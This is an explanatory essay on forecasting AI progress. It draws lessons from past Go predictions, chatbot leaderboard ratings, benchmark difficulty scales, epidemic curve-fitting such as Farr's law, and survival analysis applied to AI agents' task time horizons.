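In an interview quoted in *The Mystery of Go* (2014), Wired asked Rémi Coulom, Crazy Stone's programmer, when a machine would win without a handicap. Coulom guessed "maybe ten years" and added that he did not like making predictions. Wired thought even ten years might be too optimistic. In *Go-bot, Go* (2014), Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto expected computers to match the grand masters eventually but gave no date. They reported that programs had improved dramatically from about 2005 but more slowly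 in the few years before the article.

In March 2016, 22 months after Coulom's guess, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one.

The earlier programs were a poor reference class for AlphaGo because they shared a weakness it did not have. A chess program can judge a position roughly by counting pieces, but nobody had found a comparable rule for Go. The programs of 2014 mostly avoided judging positions by playing thousands of random games from a position to the end and counting how many they won. Schaeffer and colleagues called skipping the evaluation the best solution they had found. AlphaGo still searched through possible moves, but it also used neural networks to suggest promising moves and estimate who was winning. These networks were trained on human games and on games AlphaGo played against itself.

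In 2014 there was evidence that this might work, but it lay outside the record of Go programs. DeepMind's networks had learned to play dozens of Atari video games from pixels, according to Google's *AlphaGo*, and two teams tried deep networks on Go that year, according to the Chessprogramming wiki. A reader commenting on the Wired interview asked whether anyone had combined deep neural networks with reinforcement learning for Go, then predicted that the approach would not match the best programs. Another commenter thought ten years should be enough, but found the timing hard to predict because research budgets for Go were so small, though Google's was not.

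The carry-over conditions require the cause of change to stay the same, which it did in chess but not in Go. Go programs' improvement after 2005 had also come from a new method. One change of method in a decade is weak evidence, but it was a reason to allow for another in the next ten years.

A forecast can get the date nearly right while being wrong about how the result will be achieved. In 2007 Feng-hsiung Hsu, Deep Blue's chief engineer, also predicted that a machine would beat the best human Go players in about ten years, and he was off by only about a year. But he expected that random playouts would play no significant part in the winning machine, and AlphaGo used them.

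### Voting for chatbots

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is a website that rates language models much as chess federations rate players. According to *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a visitor types a request, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor votes for the more helpful reply. The operators then fit a Bradley–Terry model to the votes. Because the leaderboard resembles the chess record, forecasters may be tempted to extrapolate the trend in its top rating.

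Unlike chess, Arena has no rules that determine who won, only the voter's opinion. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* warns that developers may tailor their models to the formats and subjects popular on the site. Voters also tend to favour long answers with headings and lists. In 2024 the operators introduced "style control", which adds terms for length and formatting to the rating calculation so that a model gets less credit for them. This corrects only for features that someone has thought to measure, and flattery is harder to measure than length or formatting.

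Companies can also choose which results the public sees. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Arena let a few favoured companies test several models privately and publish only their preferred model's score. Meta, Google and Amazon were among those that benefited most. This breaks the fair-sample assumption. In the paper's simulations, testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points. In experiments on the live site, choosing the best score gave an advantage even when the models were identical or nearly identical.

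The operators replied that any company could submit more models for testing, that they had described pre-release testing publicly since 2024, and that scores for models nobody can use do not belong on a public list.

Suppose a company enters ten identical copies of a model, each gets 3,000 votes against equally strong opponents, and the company publishes only the highest rating. Each rating has a standard error of about 6 points, and the highest of ten is on average about 1.5 standard errors too high, so the published rating is inflated by roughly 10 points. That can change the order of a close leaderboard but hardly affects a trend measured in hundreds of points. To gain 100 points this way, a company would need far fewer votes per variant, or variants that really differ in how well they please voters. If the variants do differ, much of the published model's rating reflects a real advantage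 with voters, but an outsider still cannot tell whether the company improved its methods or just tried more variants, which is also a problem with sporting records.

The pool of models also changes over time as companies withdraw old ones and release new ones. A model from 2023 may never be compared directly with one from 2026, so their ratings have to be linked through a chain of models in between. This works if voters keep asking similar questions and judging answers by similar standards. If they start asking harder questions as models improve, a 100-point gap may not mean the same thing from one year to another.

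Even a perfectly run Arena would not measure what most forecasters want to know. A lead of 100 points means that voters prefer the higher-rated model's answer 64% of the time. That model might have solved problems the other could not, or both might have solved everything and one wrote better. When both models fail at a task, the vote still goes to the answer that the voter finds more pleasing. A chess rating could predict Kasparov's defeat because the defeat was itself a result between two players, but whether AI can run a laboratory or do a company's accounts is not that kind of result.

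Ratings can also stall while abilities keep growing. Regan describes such a ceiling in chess, where no player can be rated more than about 510 points above an engine that can draw a tenth of its games against any opponent. On Arena, if one vote in five is effectively random, even a flawless model wins only 90% of its votes against a given rival, which corresponds to a lead of about 380 points.

### Rating the tasks as well

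School testing has a way round this, called item response theory, in which the question takes the place of the second player. The chance of a right answer depends on the gap between the pupil's ability and the question's difficulty, along the same kind of curve as Elo's. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, apply the idea to AI, with whole benchmarks in place of single questions:

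$$\text{score}(m, b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

Here $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ sets how sharply scores rise as capability passes that difficulty. When $C_m = D_b$, the model scores 50%.

The team fitted this to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Most models had scores on only a few benchmarks, but those with scores on several connect the easy benchmarks to the hard ones, as shared opponents connect chess players. The zero point is arbitrary, as it is in chess ratings, and the team set it at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old test of common-sense reasoning.

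On this scale GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65, and the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year. The formula contains no dates, so the fit did not force progress to be linear. The scale can be used to forecast performance on tasks, whereas a lead on Arena cannot. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 3 and a slope of 2, GPT-5 should score 33%, and a model one year further along the trend should score 60%.

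Epoch AI, several of whose researchers worked on the paper, maintains an updated version called the Epoch Capabilities Index, which now draws on 41 benchmarks and uses different units. A model with a single rating can score very differently on different benchmarks. In the index's data, GPT-5 mini, rated 142, scored 78% on a mock version of a US school mathematics contest and 19% on FrontierMath.

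Forecasts based on the index can still miss the kind of surprise that the Go experts missed. In a backtest, Ho and colleagues extended the trend from before September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The extended trend slightly underestimated progress over the following year. Epoch AI has since reported that the frontier rose by 14 index points per year after those models appeared, compared with 6 per year for models without reasoning.

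Ho and colleagues also used a program to estimate when progress accelerated. It estimated that the rate nearly doubled, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year, in April 2024, months before the first reasoning models. In simulated data with no acceleration, the same program detected one 38% of the time, so the speed-up is better established than its date or cause.

Reducing each model to one number also loses some detail. Anthropic's Claude models did better than the formula predicts on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, but several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. An average over 38 benchmarks may therefore be the wrong reference class for a forecast about a particular job. Ho and colleagues suggest extrapolating directly from a single benchmark's data when such specialisation matters.

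The difficulty estimates are weakest for the hardest tasks, where forecasters most want to predict when AI will succeed. If every model scores close to zero on a benchmark, the data show that it is beyond the best model but give little indication of how far. Ho and colleagues wrote in December 2025 that the hardest benchmarks appeared to be well beyond existing models, and warned that their method probably overestimated the distance. FrontierMath Tier 4 was among the difficult benchmarks on their scale, and AI saturated it within nine months.

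## When do epidemic curves forecast well, and does AI progress grow like an epidemic?

Records and ratings measure a field's progress but don't explain what drives it. Epidemiologists can explain why an epidemic grows. Infected people infect others, so cases multiply until the disease runs short of people to infect or people change how they live. In 2025 and 2026, several widely read essays compared AI progress to the first weeks of COVID-19, when a small number of cases kept doubling and most people paid no attention until the number was large.

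Epidemiologists forecast by fitting a curve to case counts and extending it, or by modeling how the disease passes from person to person.

### Modelling transmission

The standard transmission model, which William Kermack and Anderson McKendrick published in 1927, divides a population into people who are susceptible ($S$), infected ($I$) and removed ($R$), meaning recovered and immune, or dead:

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = -\beta S I, \qquad \frac{dI}{dt} = \beta S I - \gamma I, \qquad \frac{dR}{dt} = \gamma I$$

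Here $\beta$ sets how easily the disease spreads and $1/\gamma$ is the average time a person stays infectious. New infections depend on the product of $S$ and $I$. At first almost everyone is susceptible, so $S$ barely changes and $I$ grows exponentially. Later, fewer people are left to infect, so growth slows.

The basic reproduction number, $R_0 = \beta N/\gamma$, is the number of people one case infects when the whole population of $N$ is susceptible. If $R_0$ is 2, the number of infectious people stops growing once half the population has caught the disease. But many people are still infectious then, so the disease keeps spreading. The share $Z$ that eventually catches it solves $Z = 1 - e^{-R_0 Z}$, which gives about 80% when $R_0$ is 2.

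Olson and Reluga (2024), in *John Cross, epidemic theory, and mathematically modeling the Norwich smallpox epidemic*, fitted the model to an outbreak that killed 530 people in Norwich, England, in 1819. John Cross, a local surgeon, recorded the deaths by month and suggested that the disease had died of "starvation". The model matches the running total of deaths with a typical error of under three, but it does so equally well with two very different sets of parameter values. In one, 3,827 people were susceptible and a sixth of those infected died. In the other, 13,333 were susceptible and about one in 21 of those infected died. Even after the epidemic is over, we can't tell from the death curve whether roughly 3,200 or 11,100 people were infected.

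A model can also fit the data well while assuming the wrong cause. Kermack and McKendrick's model assumes that people infect each other. They illustrated it with the plague in Bombay in 1906, and their curve matched the deaths well. But as Olson and Reluga point out, people in Bombay mostly caught plague from rats, by way of fleas, and the disease among the rats came and went with the seasons.

A new virus is also harder to forecast because nobody knows its infection rate. *A model for the spread of infectious diseases compatible with case data* notes that some COVID-19 modellers adjusted the rate until their predicted deaths matched the actual deaths. To that extent, they were also fitting a curve.

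### Farr's law

The tradition of fitting curves to epidemics goes back to William Farr, a statistician at England's General Register Office. In a report published in 1840, he looked for a regular pattern in the rise and fall of a smallpox epidemic that had lasted ten quarters.

Farr used the idea for a forecast in 1866, when rinderpest, or cattle plague, was killing British herds. Griscom's *The Rinderpest* cites official reports of 73,549 infected animals in the last seven months of 1865, of which about one in eight recovered. A member of parliament warned that the plague would keep growing exponentially. Farr compared the totals for successive four-week periods and found that each was larger than the last, but by a shrinking factor, so he concluded that the plague would peak and then end within months. Olson and Reluga think this was probably the first mathematical forecast of an epidemic.

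Farr's forecast of cattle deaths was also a success, according to Santillana, Tuite and colleagues (2016) in *Relatedness of the Incidence Decay with Exponential Adjustment (IDEA) Model*. The *Report of the Medical Officer of Health for Hackney* found that the deaths had "almost precisely corresponded" with Farr's curve. However, the slaughter of infected cattle, which Parliament made compulsory in February 1866, may partly explain the match.

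Later writers turned Farr's observation into a law. If $I_t$ is the number of new cases in period $t$, the growth ratio is $r_t = I_{t+1}/I_t$, and the law holds that this ratio shrinks by a constant factor:

$$r_{t+1} = K\, r_t, \qquad K < 1$$

Cases rise while $r$ is above 1 and fall once it drops below 1. The epidemiologist John Brownlee noted that the result is a normal bell curve, so an epidemic must decline exactly as fast as it grew.

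Cross's figures from Norwich allow a small backtest. Deaths in May were 4.87 times those in April, and deaths in June were 2.14 times those in May, so $K$ is 2.14/4.87, or 0.44. Multiplying the ratio by 0.44 each month gives the forecasts on the right.

| Month of 1819 | Smallpox deaths | Forecast from April–June |
|---|---|---|
| April | 15 | |
| May | 73 | |
| June | 156 | |
| July | 142 | 146 |
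| August | 84 | 60 |
| September | 42 | 11 |
| October | 10 | 1 |

The forecast for July is excellent and correctly shows deaths starting to fall. But nothing about transmission requires an epidemic to decline as fast as it grew, and this one declined more slowly, so the forecast for September is too low by a factor of nearly four.

Santillana and colleagues worked out that Farr's law should hold when only a small part of the population gets infected and precautions cut transmission by a constant factor $\rho$ with each generation of infections. The growth ratio in generation $t$ is then $R_0\rho^t$. Dividing each ratio by the one before cancels $R_0$ and leaves $\rho$, so Farr's $K$ is $\rho$. It measures how quickly people are bringing the disease under control, not how contagious the disease was to begin with. Anyone who extends Farr's curve therefore assumes, knowingly or not, that control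 will keep improving at the same rate.

*An IDEA for Short Term Outbreak Projection* tested an equivalent formula on simulated epidemics. Three or four generations of data were enough to project the whole epidemic accurately when $R_0$ was low or moderate, but the projections badly overshot when it was above 5. Real outbreaks are less regular. In the 2014 chikungunya epidemic in the Americas, $K$ jumped to well over 1 when a new wave seemed to be starting, and Santillana and colleagues suggest that such a jump might serve as a warning.

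### A bell curve for AIDS

In March 1990, Dennis Bregman and Alexander Langmuir of the University of Southern California applied Farr's law to AIDS in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. Reported US cases had risen from 920 in 1982 to 19,333 in 1987, according to The Globe and Mail's *Experts challenge U.S. report on AIDS forecasting decline* (1990), but the growth ratio had been shrinking. Bregman and Langmuir forecast 1.137 times as many cases in 1988 as in 1987, then multiplied that ratio by a constant $K$ of 0.8647 for each later year.

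| Year | Ratio to previous year | Forecast new cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 1.137 | 21,978 |
| 1989 | 0.983 | 21,604 |
| 1990 | 0.850 | 18,363 |
| 1991 | 0.735 | about 13,500 |
| 1992 | 0.636 | about 8,600 |
| 1993 | 0.550 | about 4,700 |
| 1994 | 0.475 | about 2,200 |
| 1995 | 0.411 | 921 |

So the epidemic had supposedly peaked in 1988, before the paper came out. Bregman and Langmuir projected about 200,000 cases in total, although the yearly figures on their curve from 1982 onward add up to only about 145,000.

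Both totals were far too low. The official count was already 121,645 in January 1990, and it passed 200,000 by the end of 1991 and half a million in late 1995. A broader definition of AIDS, adopted in 1993, explains some of the later cases but not a gap that large. Nishiura (2007), in *Lessons from previous predictions of HIV/AIDS in the United States and Japan*, confirms that the peak came later than forecast and that the forecast was a serious underestimate.

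The journal printed two critical editorials alongside the paper. Its editor told reporters that three "world-class" reviewers had urged publication, and that the historic approach might be right.

AIDS differed from smallpox in ways that should have ruled the method out, most importantly in the delay between infection and diagnosis. Smallpox symptoms appear within weeks, whereas someone with untreated HIV may not be diagnosed with AIDS for a decade. Cases diagnosed in 1987 mostly came from infections years earlier, and by then many cases of the 1990s were already certain to occur.

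Bregman and Langmuir's curve was too narrow to fit the incubation period of AIDS. A bell curve with a $K$ of 0.8647 has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{-\ln K}$, or about 2.6 years. A Japanese government working group, whose forecasts Nishiura also examines, used incubation times with a median of about 8.5 years and a standard deviation of about 4 years. With those incubation times, even if every American with HIV had caught it on the same day, their AIDS diagnoses would have been more spread out than the entire epidemic Bregman and Langmuir projected.

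Critics at the time could also check the forecast against a survey from the late 1980s, which implied that the number of Americans with HIV was about five times the forecast's total number of AIDS cases. For the forecast to be right, about four out of five of those people would have had to never develop AIDS.

The national count also combined several epidemics. In *Projecting the Number of New AIDS Cases in the U.S.*, Bloom and Glied (1992) reported that new infections among gay men had fallen considerably from 1983–85, and they expected people who inject drugs to become the largest group of new cases. There is no particular reason to expect the sum of epidemics at different stages to follow one bell curve.

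The main rival methods, simple extrapolation and back-calculation, were wrong in the other direction from Farr's law. Back-calculation infers past infections from AIDS cases and incubation times. Bloom and Glied found that both methods tended to project too many cases, mainly because they missed the fall in infections among gay men. Their own method used data on new infections and forecast 22,000 fewer cases for 1995 than extrapolation did. That difference alone is more than 20 times the 921 cases that Farr's law forecast for that year.

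Policymakers therefore had very little reliable guidance. The US General Accounting Office (1989), the auditor for Congress, compared 13 national forecasts of total cases by the end of 1991. Their best estimates ranged from 120,000 to 400,000. The office calculated that the data behind the forecasts might include only about two-thirds of AIDS cases and other fatal HIV illnesses, and suggested 300,000 to 480,000 as a more realistic range. The simplest models used only the trend in reported cases, while the most detailed, which simulated individual behaviour, had the least data to support them.

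### The same curve in 2020

Thirty years later, *COVID-19 pandemic and Farr's law* (Pacheco-Barrios, Cardenas-Rojas and colleagues, 2020) described the AIDS forecast as a good prediction and applied the law to COVID-19. It used data up to 10 April 2020 to forecast when the outbreak would end in 56 countries and territories, then checked the forecasts against case numbers on 10 June. Hong Kong, with a forecast end date of 20 May, had no new cases that day, and Thailand, with a date of 15 May, had four. The United States, with a date of 30 May, had 20,852. Chile, with a date of 5 June, had 5,737 and a rising curve. The law did well in places that kept the virus under control, but nobody could have used it in April to identify those places.

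The most influential early forecasts in the United States, from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington, relied on a similar assumption. *Descriptive understanding and prediction in COVID-19 modelling* (Findl and Suárez, 2021) explains that the first version of IHME's model fitted a curve to data on deaths and did not represent transmission. The curve for total deaths was the running sum of a normal distribution, so predicted daily deaths had to fall as quickly as they had risen.

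In early April 2020 the institute forecast about 60,000 American deaths by early August. The country passed that number before the end of April and had more than 150,000 deaths by early August. Lockdowns had stopped the growth, but the steep decline predicted by the bell-shaped curve did not follow. In May the institute added a transmission model.

Findl and Suárez judge this approach more favourably than its record might suggest. They argue that modellers learned something real by comparing each forecast with the deaths that followed and revising the curve, even though they lacked a causal explanation. This is a fair defence of the method as a way of learning, but later revisions were of little help to a hospital planning for the summer with the April version.

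Other forecasters had made the opposite mistake and expected the outbreak to stay small. On 20 February 2020, Good Judgment's superforecasters, who have a proven record in forecasting tournaments, gave only a 3% chance that the World Health Organization would report more than 200,000 cases a month later. It reported about 234,000.

One miss at 3% doesn't prove that a group is badly calibrated, but the case counts show how easy it was to go wrong. On 20 February the world total was about 76,000 and had nearly stopped growing. Almost all of those cases were in China, where lockdowns were working. The roughly 1,000 cases elsewhere doubled about every four days for the next month. Treating the total as one series made the outbreak seem to be levelling off, when one epidemic was ending and many others were beginning. The national AIDS count had hidden separate epidemics in the same way.

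SARS, the obvious reference class for COVID-19, was also misleading. It was caused by a closely related virus and had ended in 2003 after about 8,000 cases. But people with SARS were most infectious when they were visibly ill, which made them easier to find and isolate than people with COVID-19, who could pass it on before they had symptoms.

Pooling forecasts helped later in the pandemic, at least over short periods. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub combined weekly forecasts of deaths from dozens of teams. The combined forecast was more consistently accurate than the individual models, whose quality varied a lot. Even so, errors at 20 weeks were three to five times as large as errors at one week. Averaging can cancel the models' separate mistakes, but every team had to guess what governments and the public would do next.

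### "Think back to February 2020"

Those are the opening words of Shumer's *Something Big Is Happening* (2026), an essay by the head of an AI company. It recalls how a few people were talking about a virus overseas while everyone else went to restaurants and shook hands. Life then changed completely in about three weeks. Shumer thought AI had reached the same point. The essay had over 75 million views within days, according to Malik's *Living in the Petri Dish of the Future* (2026).

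Others had already compared AI progress to the early COVID-19 pandemic. Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, began *Failing to understand the exponential, again* (2025) with the pandemic's early weeks, then extended the trend in AI time horizons to forecast that models would work on their own for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026. *Why The World Is Underestimating AI Progress* recounts how the philosopher Will MacAskill pointed to people who foresaw the pandemic while the virus was still mostly in Wuhan. They did so by taking exponential growth seriously when news reports cited the few hundred cases outside China as a reason for calm.

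People who compare AI progress to an epidemic have a point about how easy it is to underestimate doubling. In *Exponentially counterintuitive*, which gives advice on explaining exponential growth, the epidemiologist Kucharski imagines a drop of water that doubles in size every minute inside Wembley Stadium. The stadium is full after 46 minutes, but six minutes earlier it is less than 2% full, and a spectator could reasonably think there was nothing to worry about. Kucharski recommends counting doublings. If cases have just gone from 500 to 1,000 in a week, 8,000 sounds far away, but it is only three more doublings, or three weeks at the same rate.

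This advice applies to anything growing exponentially, whatever the cause. A critic who dismisses AI because it still fails at most long tasks may be making the spectator's mistake. So far, people who extended the time-horizon trend have forecast more accurately than those who expected it to bend. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* describes how a team at Wharton fitted a flattening curve to METR's data in early 2026 and the next models landed above it.

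Another weakness in Shumer's version is that the AI time horizon doubles far more slowly than cases did in early 2020. Cases outside China were doubling every four days, which meant about five doublings, or nearly 40 times as many cases, in three weeks. METR found in a 2025 paper that the AI time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, the same growth takes about three years, and even with a doubling time of four months it would take 21 months. That is fast for a government or a profession, but it leaves time to look at new evidence and change course, whereas people had very little time to do so in March 2020.

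Infections and time horizons also measure different kinds of things. When infections double, a hospital can expect about twice as many patients, but a doubling of the time horizon could have a large or negligible effect on any particular job. Coogan, in *AI Is Not Covid*, gives the example of a surgeon who might get a better deal on booking software but whose patients still want a human to operate.

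### What would make AI keep doubling?

The comparison is much weaker as an explanation of why AI would keep growing. Infections multiply without anyone's decision, but using an AI model doesn't produce a better one. Pavón also objects, in *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay*, that COVID-19 was biological and spread regardless of institutions, whereas AI has to pass through markets, regulation, purchasing departments and liability rules.

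Like an epidemic, AI progress has feedback loops that could produce exponential or faster growth. Better models bring in revenue, which pays for more chips, which are used to train better models. AI is also increasingly useful for AI research. But forecasters have to estimate the strength of these loops from evidence about AI, not from how viruses spread. The revenue loop also depends on continued investment, and chips and electricity can run short even when money is available.

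Coogan's main argument against Shumer is that AI, unlike a virus, has no population to use up. Coogan estimates that, if energy is the limit, AI could grow by 13 to 15 orders of magnitude before it used the sun's whole output. Fifteen orders of magnitude is about 50 doublings, so this ceiling is too distant to help with a forecast for the next decade. The estimate also depends on more energy continuing to produce more ability, which is part of what a forecaster needs to find out. Anyone who fits an S-curve to AI still has to work out whether the data can reveal a nearer ceiling.

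In most countries, the first wave of COVID-19 stopped growing in the spring of 2020 because people stayed at home, not because the virus had reached the population limit. The great majority of people had still not caught it. Santillana and colleagues had already made this point about epidemics in general: changes in behaviour and public health measures can end them long before susceptible people run out. The comparison is most useful for AI here, though neither Shumer nor Coogan uses it this way. AI progress could slow far short of any physical limit because companies cut spending or governments restrict training, and forecasters could not foresee either decision from a curve fitted to past progress.

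Some criticism of Shumer is about tone. In *Something big is happening in AI*, Chilson and Frazier (2026) object that opening with a pandemic that killed millions is bound to frighten people. They also argue that AI is an opportunity to take up rather than an epidemic to wait out. They may be right that the opening frightens readers, but a frightening forecast can still be accurate.

Astral Codex Ten points out that AI forecasters understand the causes of growth less well than epidemiologists do. An epidemiologist can forecast an outbreak by learning how fast the disease spreads, how quickly people recover and how many are susceptible. AI forecasters know roughly what data centres cost and how quickly companies can build them, but much less about how long researchers will keep finding new sources of training data, or why performance improves so predictably as models get larger. The closest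 AI equivalent of a transmission model would therefore have separate estimates for spending, chips, data and research ideas, and a forecaster would have to support each one with evidence from AI.

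## Can survival statistics from medicine predict when AI agents fail?

Medical statisticians use survival analysis to estimate how long patients are likely to live after a diagnosis or an operation. Since 2025, several researchers have applied it to AI agents, which are AI models that use tools such as a code editor to carry out a task in many steps. In this work, failing the task takes the place of a patient's death.

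### Survival curves and hazard rates

A survival curve $S(t)$ gives the share of patients still alive at time $t$. The hazard rate is the chance of dying in the next moment for someone who has lived this long:

$$\lambda(t) = -\frac{S'(t)}{S(t)}$$

Suppose 1,000 patients start a trial, and 900 are alive after one year and 810 after two. Fewer people died in the second year, but the risk to each survivor was 10% in both years. When this risk, called the hazard, is constant, the number of survivors declines exponentially with a fixed half-life. Radioactive atoms behave this way, since an old atom is no more likely to decay in the next minute than a new one.

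Most hazards change with time, and the usual next step is the Weibull curve, which has one extra number for that change. If $h$ is the time by which half the patients have died, the curve is

$$S(t) = 2^{-(t/h)^k}$$

The hazard is constant when the shape parameter $k$ is 1. It falls over time when $k$ is below 1, as it does after an operation whose first days are the most dangerous, and rises when $k$ is above 1, as it does in old age.

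### What counts as time

For an AI agent, $t$ is the time a skilled human would need for the task, not the time the agent takes, and $h$ is the agent's time horizon. The two times differ because agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The hazard is therefore a chance of failing per minute of human work.

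A bigger difference from medicine is that a doctor follows the same patients and records when each one dies, whereas METR's horizon data show only whether the agent had completed the task at the end. An agent that failed a two-hour task might have gone wrong in the first minute or the last. The survival curve comes from comparing the agent's results on short tasks with its results on other, longer tasks. The medical equivalent would be to check one group of patients after a month and a different group, with different illnesses, after a year.

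### A half-life for each agent

In May 2025, Oxford researcher Toby Ord proposed modelling AI agents' success rates with an exponential curve. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) uses METR's results on 170 tasks to compare this curve with the logistic curve METR had fitted for each agent. The exponential fits roughly as well overall, with one adjustable parameter instead of two. Under this model, METR's 50% time horizon is the agent's half-life.

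Ord's explanation was that a long task is a series of smaller ones, and failing any of them fails the whole task. Doubling the length then squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. This would also explain why an agent that can do an eight-hour task can't reliably do a 16-hour one.

If the hazard is constant, the 50% horizon also determines the horizon at every other success rate. The 80% horizon, for example, must be $\ln 0.8/\ln 0.5$, or 0.32, times the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model in the data, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Ord thought that this ratio, 0.25, was close enough to 0.32 given the noise. But the March 2025 version of METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* describes 80% horizons as roughly five times shorter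 than 50% horizons across models. A Weibull curve with a shape of 0.7 gives a ratio of one fifth, so there was already a hint that the hazard was not constant.

The constant-hazard theory fitted people less well than it fitted AI agents. People succeeded on about half the tasks that took an hour and a half. With a constant hazard, their success rate would have fallen to 6% on 12-hour tasks, but it was still above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at recovering from mistakes, or that the graph mixed people of different ability.

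### Hamilton's Weibull curves

Hamilton (2026) started from a puzzle about cancer. A blue whale has about a thousand times as many cells as a person and lives longer, yet it does not get cancer a thousand times as often, probably because large animals evolved better ways of correcting errors. Hamilton wondered whether AI models also become better at correcting errors as they grow, and fitted Weibull curves to METR's data to find out.

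Every model had a shape parameter below 1. The leading models had values between 0.6 and 0.9, and humans had a value of 0.37. Hamilton took these values to mean that agents become less likely to fail once they survive the early part of a task, and that this drop in risk is much larger for people than for AI. More capable models had a lower hazard overall, but the shape parameter showed no correlation with model size.

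Within two weeks, Ord had withdrawn the assumption of a constant hazard rate. *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* explains that he changed his mind because the shape parameter was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since a curve with an extra adjustable parameter always fits at least as well.

The change matters most far from the 50% mark. The table shows a hypothetical agent with a one-hour half-life under a constant hazard, a Weibull curve with a shape of 0.7, and the logistic curve from the earlier time-horizon example. The logistic curve has a slope of 0.6, which METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives as the rough average for its main set of tasks.

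| | Constant hazard | Weibull, shape 0.7 | Logistic, slope 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on 15-minute tasks | 84% | 77% | 77% |
| Success on 1-hour tasks | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Success on 2-hour tasks | 25% | 32% | 35% |
| Success on 4-hour tasks | 6% | 16% | 23% |
| Success on 8-hour tasks | 0.4% | 5% | 14% |
| 80% horizon | 19 minutes | 12 minutes | 12 minutes |
| 99% horizon | 52 seconds | 9 seconds | 18 seconds |

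With a shape parameter of 0.7, the agent does better on long tasks than a constant hazard implies, and worse on short ones. Its 80% horizon falls from 19 minutes to 12. Someone who needs a dependable agent for 15-minute tasks should therefore be less optimistic after Hamilton's correction, even though a falling hazard sounds encouraging.

The Weibull and logistic curves are nearly the same in the middle of the table, and METR's data aren't enough to tell which is better. Hamilton found that each curve fitted better for seven models, with the logistic slightly ahead in a combined analysis. The curves differ at the extremes. Ord reported that the Weibull fits put the 99% horizon at a twentieth of the logistic figure, a far larger gap than in the table, and concluded that nobody knows the length of task at which agents are 99% reliable. Hamilton estimated that distinguishing the curves at failure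 rates around 0.01% would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 easy tasks, and METR has 228 tasks in all. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, partly because a few broken tasks could change the result.

This uncertainty also affects forecast dates. Suppose horizons at every success rate double every seven months, the pace METR reported in 2025. The 99% horizon would then reach one hour about three and a half years after the 50% horizon did if the hazard is constant, or about five years after if the shape parameter is 0.7.

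### Frailty

Hamilton and Ord both attribute the falling curve to something that happens during a task. A more mundane explanation is that some tasks are harder than others of the same length.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all tasks at every length are easy and half are hard. The agent has a constant hazard on both kinds, with a half-life of four hours on easy tasks and 15 minutes on hard ones. At one hour it succeeds on 84% of the easy tasks and 6% of the hard ones, an average of 45%. At two hours it succeeds on 71% of the easy tasks and almost none of the hard ones, an average of 36%. A single constant hazard would give 45% squared, or 20%, at two hours. Because hard tasks make up a shrinking share of the successes as tasks get longer, one curve fitted to these averages would show a falling hazard, even though the hazard never falls on any task.

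Demographers have known about this problem since the 1970s and call the hidden difference between individuals frailty. Frail people tend to die first, leaving a tougher group of survivors, so the group's death rate can fall while each member's own risk stays the same or rises. Ord had mentioned this possibility for AI tasks in a footnote to the 2025 essay.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, calculated how much variation in task difficulty can distort the fitted curve. Any Weibull curve with a shape of 1 or less could come entirely from tasks with constant hazards, and so could METR's logistic curve whenever the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon. If difficulty multiplies the hazard and varies in the same way at every task length, the fitted shape is only a lower limit on the shape within tasks. Hamilton's fitted shape of 0.6 is compatible with a within-task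 shape of 0.6, 1 or 2, meaning a hazard that falls, stays constant or rises. When Zhao simulated an agent with a constant hazard within each task and varied the tasks' difficulty, the fitted shape was 0.53.

Tasks of equal length differ a lot in how often AI agents succeed at them. According to METR, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, and failed every time on another third. Nguyen and Fithian found that all of an agent's runs at the same task had the same result in 83% of cases. That figure would be about 60% if the runs were independent and the odds of success depended only on how long the task takes people.

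The human shape parameter of 0.37 mixes different people as well as different tasks, so it is weak evidence that people recover from mistakes better than AI agents do.

### What repeated runs can recover

An agent can attempt the same task many times, whereas a patient can die only once. METR usually runs each task six times. If runs of the same task tend to have similar outcomes, the tasks must differ in difficulty. Zhao's method uses that similarity to separate these differences, called frailty, from the shape of the hazard within a task.

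Let $Z$ be the hidden difficulty of a task, so that one run succeeds with probability $e^{-Z(t/s)^k}$, where $s$ sets the scale. Two independent runs both succeed with the square of that:

$$e^{-2Z(t/s)^k} = e^{-Z\left(2^{1/k}\,t/s\right)^k}$$

The right-hand side is the chance that a single run succeeds on an equally difficult task $2^{1/k}$ times as long. This holds for every value of $Z$, so it also holds for the average, however difficulty is distributed. For example, $k$ is 1 if two successes in a row on one-hour tasks are as likely as one success on two-hour tasks, and 2 if they are as likely as one success on tasks of about 1.4 hours.

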